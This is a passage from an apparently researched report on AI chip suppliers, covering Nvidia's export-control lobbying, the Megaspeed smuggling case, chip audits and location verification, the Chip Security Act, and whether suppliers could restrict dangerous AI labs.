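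Integrated suppliers have taken more mixed positions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have held developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. The cluster rules would have applied to Google and Amazon as cloud companies, and hardly at all to Nvidia. Google raised strong objections to the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law without the cluster rules. Anthropic endorsed it, and trade groups that include Google and Amazon opposed it. Google and Amazon both signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer.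 Nvidia was not among the first signatories, though its language models were probably too small to fall under the code's safety chapter.

Anthropic has opposed Nvidia most openly over China. In April 2025 it called for stricter export controls on chips and described smugglers who had hidden them in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that selling such chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In February Anthropic gave $20 million, four times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and export controls.

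The dispute is evidence about how much power a supplier has over a lab. Nvidia sells Anthropic chips and was about to become a shareholder, yet Anthropic kept attacking a policy that Nvidia cared about. But Anthropic could fall back on TPUs and Trainium chips, and a lab that relied entirely on Nvidia might have kept quiet. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

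Investors have begun to ask whether politics could end the boom. On Nvidia's call in November 2026, shortly after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Kress answered that agents would keep demand growing into 2028 and that Nvidia would keep talking to every part of the government, 东方财富网 reported.

### When the government takes a share

A government that earns money from a sale has a reason to approve it. Suppose an H200 costs Nvidia a quarter of its $27,000 price to make and the duty applies to the full price. If an American company buys the chip, Nvidia makes about $20,000 in gross profit and, at its tax rate of roughly 16%, pays about $3,200 in tax. If a Chinese company buys it, the government collects $6,750 in duty and about $2,200 in tax on the smaller profit. The government therefore collects nearly three times as much from the Chinese sale.

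The government's 25% share of H200 sales to China has so far been too small to influence anyone. For the July quarter it would be at most about $220 million, while Nvidia recorded $11.8 billion of income tax for the same period. If China had bought 2 million H200s in a year, the government would have received about $13.5 billion, and officials who wanted to stop the sales would have had to explain how to replace that money.

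The share also gives Nvidia less reason to make these sales. Nvidia keeps about $13,500 of gross profit on an H200 sold to China and $20,000 on one sold elsewhere, and it told investors in August that the Chinese shipments were lowering its overall margin. During a shortage, it would earn more by using the same factory capacity for customers outside China. Its lobbying makes more sense as preparation for the years after the shortage, when it will need new buyers and Huawei will be a stronger competitor.

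The payment does not make a dangerous sale safer, though supporters of the arrangement can say that it gives the public part of the profit from a sale the government has judged to be safe. If a chip in a Chinese data centre threatens US security, 25% is poor compensation, and if it does not, the licence has no purpose except to collect money. Allied governments that the United States has pressed to restrict their own exports, such as the Netherlands in the case of ASML, may reasonably ask whether the United States considers these sales a threat. Few people are in a position to challenge the payment in court, because the companies that make it have agreed to it in return for access to China.

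The November rule shows that the money has not stopped the government from tightening controls. But Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include an end to H200 licences. The government thus restricted the renting of chips abroad, from which it collects no duty, and left in place the sales on which it collects 25%. One innocent explanation is that Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips, which are far better than the H200. But a cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been sold to China.

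## Tracking chips after they are sold

Export limits work only if somebody knows where the chips are and who is using them. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which rent computing to users. Huang told senators in December 2026 that smuggling was hard for Nvidia to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). A supplier can still learn a lot from customer checks, audits and the chips themselves. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, is the best-documented test of how well these methods work.

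### Checks before a sale

A supplier can spot orders that make no commercial sense by asking who owns the buyer, how the buyer earns its money and where it will install the chips. In one US smuggling case, Grunewald notes, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Dividing $2.5 billion by Nvidia's own figure for Blackwell, about $25 billion of equipment per gigawatt, also gives about 100 megawatts, so a supplier could do this check with simple arithmetic and a list of Thai data centres.

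But somebody has to act on the answers. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to two congressional committee chairmen on 2 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said that Megaspeed's ownership structure and lack of revenue had raised no red flags when Nvidia took it on as a customer. *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

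Teter also confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, which weakens Huang's point about distance. But Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it puts a company on its "no-sell" list, so a server maker could keep supplying a company that Nvidia had already cut off.

Nvidia also gives some cloud companies the title of Cloud Partner, which other businesses may take as a sign that Nvidia has vetted them. The title is little evidence of what a partner does afterwards. Megaspeed obtained it quickly and still had it in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first Cloud Partners in South-East Asia, has been charged in Singapore with running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

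### What an audit can prove

Each chip has a serial number, so an auditor can compare a supplier's sales records with the equipment in a building. Checking a random sample is often enough. If a share m of the chips is missing and the auditor looks for n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)^n.

A modest audit can detect large-scale diversion but can't rule out small losses. Suppose a customer has bought 136,000 chips and 50,000 are missing. An auditor who tried to locate ten chips, chosen at random, would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were missing, the auditor would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. If 136 were missing, about as many as fill two of Nvidia's racks, the auditor would need to check about 3,000.

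The calculation assumes that the supplier's sales records are complete and that the customer lets the auditor see any chip on the list. An audit also covers only the day it takes place. Rehman (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

Even a perfect count of chips does not show who is using them, because a customer in another country can use them over the internet. To identify the users, an auditor needs the cloud company's customer records and a way to confirm who is behind each account.

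### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification uses a message's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. Each chip holds a secret key, and a server in a known place has the matching public key. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server then checks the signature and records the time taken. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most about 100t kilometres away.

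Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 400 kilometres, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur. It cannot be in Sanya, on China's southern coast, because Sanya is about 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would have to be within 600 kilometres.

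A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including in a Malaysian data centre with a congested network. Servers in several places can narrow the area, but only fast replies are conclusive. A chip in a warehouse doesn't reply at all, so the verifier still has to send somebody to look for it.

The method also can't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a local bank or Alibaba is renting it. (Controls on what a chip may compute are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

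### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The company put servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, according to Grunewald. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

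The gap of 50,000 chips may reflect poor record-keeping as much as missing chips. Stanciuc describes it as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If that is right, Nvidia did not know how many chips Megaspeed had, so it could not have known how many to look for.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. The following month it said it had checked more warehouses, and it later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not published how many it found in the warehouses. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reported that Huang went further in October 2026, saying Nvidia had "counted every one".

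Teter was more careful under oath. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. His account deserves more weight than Huang's interview because it was sworn and did not help Nvidia. It is consistent with Nvidia having found most of the missing chips. At the average import price of about $34,000, 50,000 chips would be worth $1.7 billion. That is a lot to leave in warehouses during a shortage, but even Microsoft has had chips waiting for buildings with power.

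### When did Nvidia stop selling?

Accounts from Stanciuc, Inquisitr and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) conflict on when Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

| Who, and when | Account |
|---|---|
| Nvidia to Bloomberg, mid-November 2025 | It had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the answer was no |
| Nvidia spokesman to the *Wall Street Journal*, by November 2026 | Nvidia banned all sales and shipments in June 2025 |
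| US Justice and Commerce departments, 16 November 2026 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025 |
| Huang, under oath, 1 December 2026 | He could not confirm the date and learned of the block "quite a bit later" |
| Teter, under oath, 2 December 2026 | He ordered the block in October 2025 and told Huang "right away" |

Teter said he acted after Megaspeed refused Nvidia's staff full access to a site in Malaysia. He recalled Megaspeed saying that they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection there.

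According to Malaysian trade records cited by Stanciuc, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The chips therefore arrived after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, whether that block came in June or October. If it came in October, server makers may already have had the chips, and Nvidia's failure to notify them automatically could explain the delivery. If it came in June, five months is a long time for such a large shipment to remain undelivered. Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but $787 million of new chips would be hard to classify as either.

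### What investigators have alleged and found

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The Justice Department later took over and is leading a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates on its Entity List, so US companies need a licence to sell to them and will usually not get one (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The government can list a company on suspicion, without a conviction.

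On 8 December prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes him as the head of an electronics company that works with Megaspeed. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he conspired with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Each man faces three conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling and fraud against the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

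Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China, and that some customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the scheme deceived US inspectors about servers that had already left for China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). If so, government inspections can fail, as Nvidia's can.

Prosecutors still have to prove these charges. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed, and it doesn't accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips. It says it takes export rules "extremely seriously" and has hired a US law firm to carry out a full inventory.

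Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), over suspected false declarations about servers. In February 2026 they concluded there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly understated her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

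Smuggling a restricted chip into China is a crime, while renting the same chip to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia has generally been legal for owners based outside China. The November 2026 licensing rule limits large rentals, but earlier ones still do not count as diversion. Most of what outsiders know about Megaspeed's business with Alibaba is about rentals.

Ownership can still be hard to determine. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and most of Megaspeed's directors were reportedly in China. Grunewald writes that this makes it look almost as if Megaspeed were a Chinese company or Alibaba owned the chips. Customer checks could in principle answer such questions, but a signal showing where the chips are could not.

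Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing. Nobody has a complete count of either kind, so he draws on trade records, criminal cases, Chinese financing documents and press interviews. Some of this evidence is disputed. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, for example, disputes financing documents indicating that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China.

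A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the number of uncounted chips. Epoch AI's figure of about 1 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies leaves out both kinds. The omitted chips would have to add about 900,000 H100-equivalents to make up 47% of the combined total. Half that amount would make the share 31%, and double would make it 64%. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report he wrote with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, gives a wide range for the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000.

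On the same assumptions, the 50,000 chips that Nvidia initially failed to find would be 3% to 6% of China's AI computing, depending on how many were Blackwells. All 136,000 chips would be 7% to 16%. Even if every missing chip had gone to China, Megaspeed would probably have contributed more to China's AI computing through rental than through smuggling.

Grunewald cites a larger allegation from The Information, which reported, based on accounts from two people, that about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips were shipped into China through Chinese companies. These may include some of the chips Megaspeed bought, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

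Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, proposed the Chip Security Act in 2025 with bipartisan support. An August version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies with export licences would also have had to report diversion.

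The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the new urgency to the indictment of Liaw a week earlier. The version that Rehman quotes requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, but Commerce would choose whether that mechanism is software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law by accepting audits, without requiring any new feature on the chips, and Nvidia already carries out audits.

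Senators planned in July to attach the act to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the year-end defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the package then, so the act was not yet law.

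### Nvidia's software and its objections

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own version of location verification, as software that data centre operators could choose to install, initially for Blackwell chips. The software monitors the health and inventory of an operator's GPUs and estimates their location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. This helps an honest cloud company keep track of its equipment, but Nvidia learns little about customers that decline to install the software, and those are the customers an investigator would most want to check.

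Nvidia objects to making such features compulsory. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He contrasted it with a phone-finding app, which the owner can switch off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly argues that the bill's compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips.

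The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Commerce could not demand a kill switch under the bill, but a supplier could still add one. The clause still answers most of Reber's argument, because a chip that reports its location and keeps working in the wrong country has no kill switch.

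The objection about new vulnerabilities is stronger, since any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. But Nvidia's recent chips can already sign statements about themselves to prove to customers that they are genuine, and Nvidia's optional software builds on this ability. A compulsory version would add the most risk if it let more parties query the chips or if operators could not update it.

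Technical feasibility no longer seems to be the main dispute. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who backs the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Nvidia has clearer commercial reasons to worry. China's regulator questioned the company about the H20 in 2025 after American lawmakers had called for tracking, and buyers in other countries may also dislike a chip that sends information to its American maker. Supporters answer that verification would help Nvidia abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips went.

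Location checks would have partly helped at Megaspeed. If the chips in data centres had responded quickly to servers in Singapore or Malaysia, officials could have confirmed within a day how many were there. Chips in Nvidia's additional warehouses would not have responded, so someone would still have had to open the crates to count them.

### Can a seller police its own sales?

Nvidia had little financial need for Megaspeed, whose purchases were less than 2% of the roughly $290 billion of data centre products that Nvidia sold over the period. Chips were in short supply, so other customers would have bought most of those that Megaspeed did. A desire for revenue therefore does little to explain why Nvidia failed to ask more questions. That motive will be stronger after the shortage, when refusing a doubtful buyer means losing a sale.

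Nvidia had a political reason not to search thoroughly for diverted chips. It was telling Washington that there was no evidence of diversion while it lobbied to sell more chips to China, and a finding that tens of thousands had disappeared would have damaged its case. Its audit of the customer therefore also served as evidence in its dispute with regulators.

Nvidia also did not keep its distance from the customer. After Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang in 2025, Teter asked the head of BIS about the investigation and told Megaspeed's lawyer what they had discussed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. An independent inspector would not normally do that. Jensen Huang, who briefly resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, testified that nobody at Nvidia had known about it, so it could not have affected what staff told him about Megaspeed. Teter said that Jensen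 Huang accepted the block, which gives some support to the view that the relationship did not protect Megaspeed. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the two committee chairmen, who want stricter export controls, said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems.

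The government's record is not much better. Commerce checked on Megaspeed's chips in late 2024 but did not blacklist the company until November 2026, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted it listed for months. Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off at least 13 months before the blacklisting, going by Teter's later date, with no legal order to do so.

A supplier knows which chips it made, which server maker bought them and often which cloud company they went to next. Regulators need those records, and few other organisations can provide them. But the Megaspeed case is a good reason not to let the supplier also decide whether the count is complete. A year after Nvidia checked the additional warehouses, it has not said how many chips it found in them. An outside auditor could draw a random sample from Nvidia's records, look for those chips and publish the result.

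## Whether chip suppliers could act as a safety check

A chip supplier could refuse to sell to a lab that takes dangerous risks, attach conditions to its sales, or build chips that let others verify what they are computing. Some of these measures would work quickly and others would take years. Suppliers have little commercial reason to use any of them against their largest customers.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

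Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known early case for controlling AI through chips. They argued that computing hardware has four useful properties. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a company can't use a chip it doesn't have, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can use it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, only a few companies can make it.

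These properties help more with training than with use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping a dangerous model before training than afterwards. He also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. He warns that control gets harder as chips spread and methods improve, and that nobody knows how much of either would be too much.

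Barnett recommends limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would keep chips in a few places that inspectors could watch. It would also strengthen the large cloud companies and deprive Nvidia of the small customers it wants, so a supplier is unlikely to adopt the idea voluntarily.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) disputes the focus on computing, arguing that it persists because export officials already know how to inspect and license chips, even though an AI model's performance also depends on data and algorithms. Ease of enforcement is still a good reason to choose a measure that affects the risk. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, halving a lab's training computation sets it back about two and a half months, so control over chips gives real but limited control over what AI can do.

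### What each supplier could do

The table lists the main options. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who could use it | Time to take effect | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off rented chips | Google, Amazon and other clouds | Hours to days | Immediate |
| Refuse new sales | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | Months | None |
| Attach conditions to sales | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | From the next contract | Only through software and service |
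| Report large purchases | Nvidia, Google, TSMC | Weeks | Past sales records would show many of them |
| Build chips that prove their use | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Years | Possible for some designs |
| Make fewer chips | TSMC, memory makers | Months | None |
| Supply fewer lithography machines | ASML | A year or more | None |

Labs rent most of their chips from cloud providers, so these providers could act fastest. Google, for example, could suspend a lab's access to TPUs, which would stop the lab from training or running models on them. Cloud providers already suspend customers who break their rules, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates suspension among the measures that are ready to use. A lab with several suppliers could move some of its work to the others, and a lab with its own data centres could keep using the chips there.

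A refusal by Nvidia to sell to a lab would take effect slowly, because the lab would keep its existing chips. Suppose every supplier stopped selling to a lab whose computing had been growing 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's total. After a year, the lab would have about 30% of the computing it had planned. Smaller training runs would put it roughly four months behind, and slower research would add to the delay.

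Nvidia could also withhold replacement parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in GPUs or their memory. Even if every interruption had required a new chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate.

TSMC and the memory makers usually don't know which lab will use an Nvidia GPU. But a custom chip has one main customer, so TSMC could stop making OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, without affecting other labs. Labs that design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia therefore make it easier for TSMC to cut them off individually. TSMC has cut off a chip designer before. In 2024 it stopped supplying the Chinese company Sophgo after one of Sophgo's chips turned up in a Huawei product.

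ASML can't target a particular lab. If it withheld new machines, TSMC would keep using those it has, and only future growth in production would suffer. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could disable its most advanced machines remotely. Doing so would eventually halt nearly all production of advanced chips, including those in phones and ordinary servers, so it would be useful only in an extreme emergency.

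### Conditions and reports

Nvidia already restricts how customers use some of its products. Since about 2017, the licence for its consumer graphics drivers has barred most data centre use. A similar clause could require a lab to let outsiders test its models before it starts a very large training run. The clause would bind only the company that signed it, so Nvidia would have to make cloud providers include it in their own contracts with labs.

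Nvidia could also attach safety conditions to its financial guarantees. Its guarantee in Ohio secured a site that excludes most other suppliers' chips. Nvidia could also have asked for independent safety audits there, with little downside for itself.

Suppliers could also warn governments early about large AI projects, since they often receive customers' forecasts before a data centre exists. A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about 50,000 H100s, to report them. Officials could have checked those reports against suppliers' sales records, though the Megaspeed case shows that such records can be incomplete.

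Cloud providers could report how customers use the chips. Ansari cites tests in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide their activity, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who are.

### Chips that prove what they are doing

Recent accelerators can prove which software they are running, a process called attestation. When an H100 starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, and it can then send a report signed with its secret key. A bank can use this report to confirm that a cloud company is protecting the bank's data. Regulators would need proof of what thousands of chips were computing together, which is much harder to produce.

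*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an approach in which a developer declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the model's parameters and data will be. The chips keep logs that a verifier can compare with the declaration. Parameters change during training but not during inference, so a change would expose training that was declared as inference. A developer could still cheat by adding chips that keep no logs.

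According to Ansari, attestation on the H100 generation covers only one GPU at a time. Nvidia says Vera Rubin extends the underlying protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, but a frontier training run needs hundreds or thousands of racks.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret key and can also destroy the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it to millions of chips would require their owners to cooperate.

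Chips could also be designed to work only with permission. Ansari describes a plan to spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each of which would disable part of it unless the chip received a fresh licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that shutting a chip down completely would also stop harmless work, and proposes chips that slow down AI tasks only when necessary. It also notes that most ideas for enforcing rules through hardware are still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

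Nvidia's experience with cryptocurrency shows how the limits that suppliers put on their chips can fail. In 2021 it made a new graphics card run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed it completely. The miners were only after modest profits, and a government trying to train a secret model could spend far more on defeating a limit.

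Slowing the connections between groups of chips would be a simpler limit. For example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow outside connection could send answers to users but could not exchange with other groups the updates needed to train a model together. With each chip running at a third of an H100's peak speed, one group would take 37 years to do 10^26 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses requiring manufacturers to build such limits into chips, but notes that a developer might get around them by splitting a training run into many small parts.

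Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Four years looks too long for the second step if AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, because chips sold in the first two years after the feature arrived would then provide about 90% of the world's capacity. But the older chips in use at the end of 2025 could do about a thousand training runs of 10^26 operations every three months, so new hardware could limit the largest future runs but not runs of today's size.

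### What refusing would cost Nvidia

Nvidia loses almost nothing by refusing a start-up's order while other customers are waiting to pay the same price. It would lose more by refusing the largest labs, because they plan to keep buying after the shortage ends. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments of about 12 gigawatts could bring Nvidia up to $360 billion in gross profit. If Nvidia cut OpenAI off after the Ohio leases had started, it might also cause a default and have to cover it. Its shares and guarantees therefore make it less willing to refuse the labs most likely to build a dangerous model.

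Slowing total output would cost Nvidia its full margin on every lost sale. If Nvidia alone cut its fiscal 2028 sales by 10%, it would lose about $54 billion in gross profit. It provides only about three-fifths of new computing capacity, and older chips would keep running, so on the earlier estimates frontier AI would fall less than two weeks behind after a year. Competitors would probably use some of the memory and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia gave up, which would shorten the delay further.

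A limit on all suppliers would affect Nvidia differently, because it could raise prices without losing customers to competitors. If a 10% cut in quantity raised prices by about 11%, buyers would pay Nvidia the same total for less computing, and Nvidia would save about $20 billion in production costs. Sastry and colleagues thought such a limit was unlikely to raise chipmakers' profits, since companies with so much power over prices should already be charging whatever earns them the most. But Nvidia seems to be charging less than it could during the shortage, so a limit might well raise its profit. Nvidia could still object if it had already promised to buy parts that it could no longer use.

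Sastry and colleagues also discuss a "compute reserve", in which a government buys most or all of the best chips at market prices and controls when AI developers get them. The government might review the risks every six months and, if AI seemed to be advancing too fast, hold back half of each order until the next review. Suppliers would keep their revenue, and taxpayers would bear the cost. At Nvidia's forecast sales, holding back a tenth of its products would tie up about $74 billion a year, and the chips would lose value as newer ones appeared.

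### How large a penalty would deter a forbidden sale

Suppose the law forbids Nvidia to sell a gigawatt of equipment to a particular lab and no other customer wants it. The sale would bring about $30 billion in gross profit. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $150 billion to make the sale unprofitable on average. That is about seven months of Nvidia's net profit at the October quarter's rate.

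The required penalty is much smaller during a shortage. If another customer would buy the equipment at the normal price of $40 billion, Nvidia gains from the forbidden sale only if the lab pays more. The last column assumes the lab pays 10% more.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if nobody else would buy | Penalty needed if another buyer is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $150 billion | $20 billion |
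| 50% | $60 billion | $8 billion |
| 80% | $37.5 billion | $5 billion |

US export law generally limits civil fines to twice the value of the sale, or $80 billion in this case. If Nvidia had no other buyer for the chips, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 37.5%. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. Officials estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales, but a fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it expects to be caught at least half the time.

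Besides fines, executives can face prison, and a company can lose the right to export, which would hurt Nvidia far more than $80 billion. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, so the chance of detecting this sale is probably well above 20%. A 20% chance is more realistic for thousands of small sales through resellers. These resellers may have few assets, so a court could fine them billions and collect almost nothing. Governments would probably achieve more by improving detection than by raising fines.

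### What suppliers have said and done

Bloomberg asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in October 2026 whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He said he would talk to the customer first, and that there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge other companies' use of a general-purpose technology. His answer suggests Nvidia had not yet faced such a case.

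Nvidia can refuse customers on a large scale when it has a strong reason. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* that the company built a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that its stricter checks left more than half of its earlier customers there unable to buy. The likely reason was export control, since smuggling through the region had become a political problem. A similar list based on labs' safety practices would need criteria that Nvidia has not published.

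Cloud providers have also cut off customers over how they used a service. In September 2025 Microsoft, which designs and rents out AI chips, disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. The dispute was about human rights rather than the safety of an AI model, but it shows that a large supplier will sometimes act against an important customer.

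Huang's other statements suggest that he would need very strong evidence of danger. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reported that he favoured closing labs whose experiments were unsafe, but treated this as a matter of the labs' own legal liability and called the current fears a distraction. He also told CBS News that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can". *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reported that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a few weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. An executive who sees no such risk is unlikely to cut off a lab because of it.

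Nvidia supports some safety work. It promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. The company earns that much net profit in about eight hours. It also has a commercial interest in the research, because customers who trust agents will use more of them and buy more chips to run them.

### Could a lab get round a refusal?

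Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing required for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run of 10^26 operations now takes about 19,000 H100s for 90 days at a third of their peak speed. After three years, a run with the same result would take about 700 chips if the requirement fell threefold each year, 90 if it fell sixfold and less than one if it fell sixtyfold. Suppliers checking their sales could detect a purchase of 19,000 chips, but they might miss one of 700 and would almost certainly miss the sale of a single chip.

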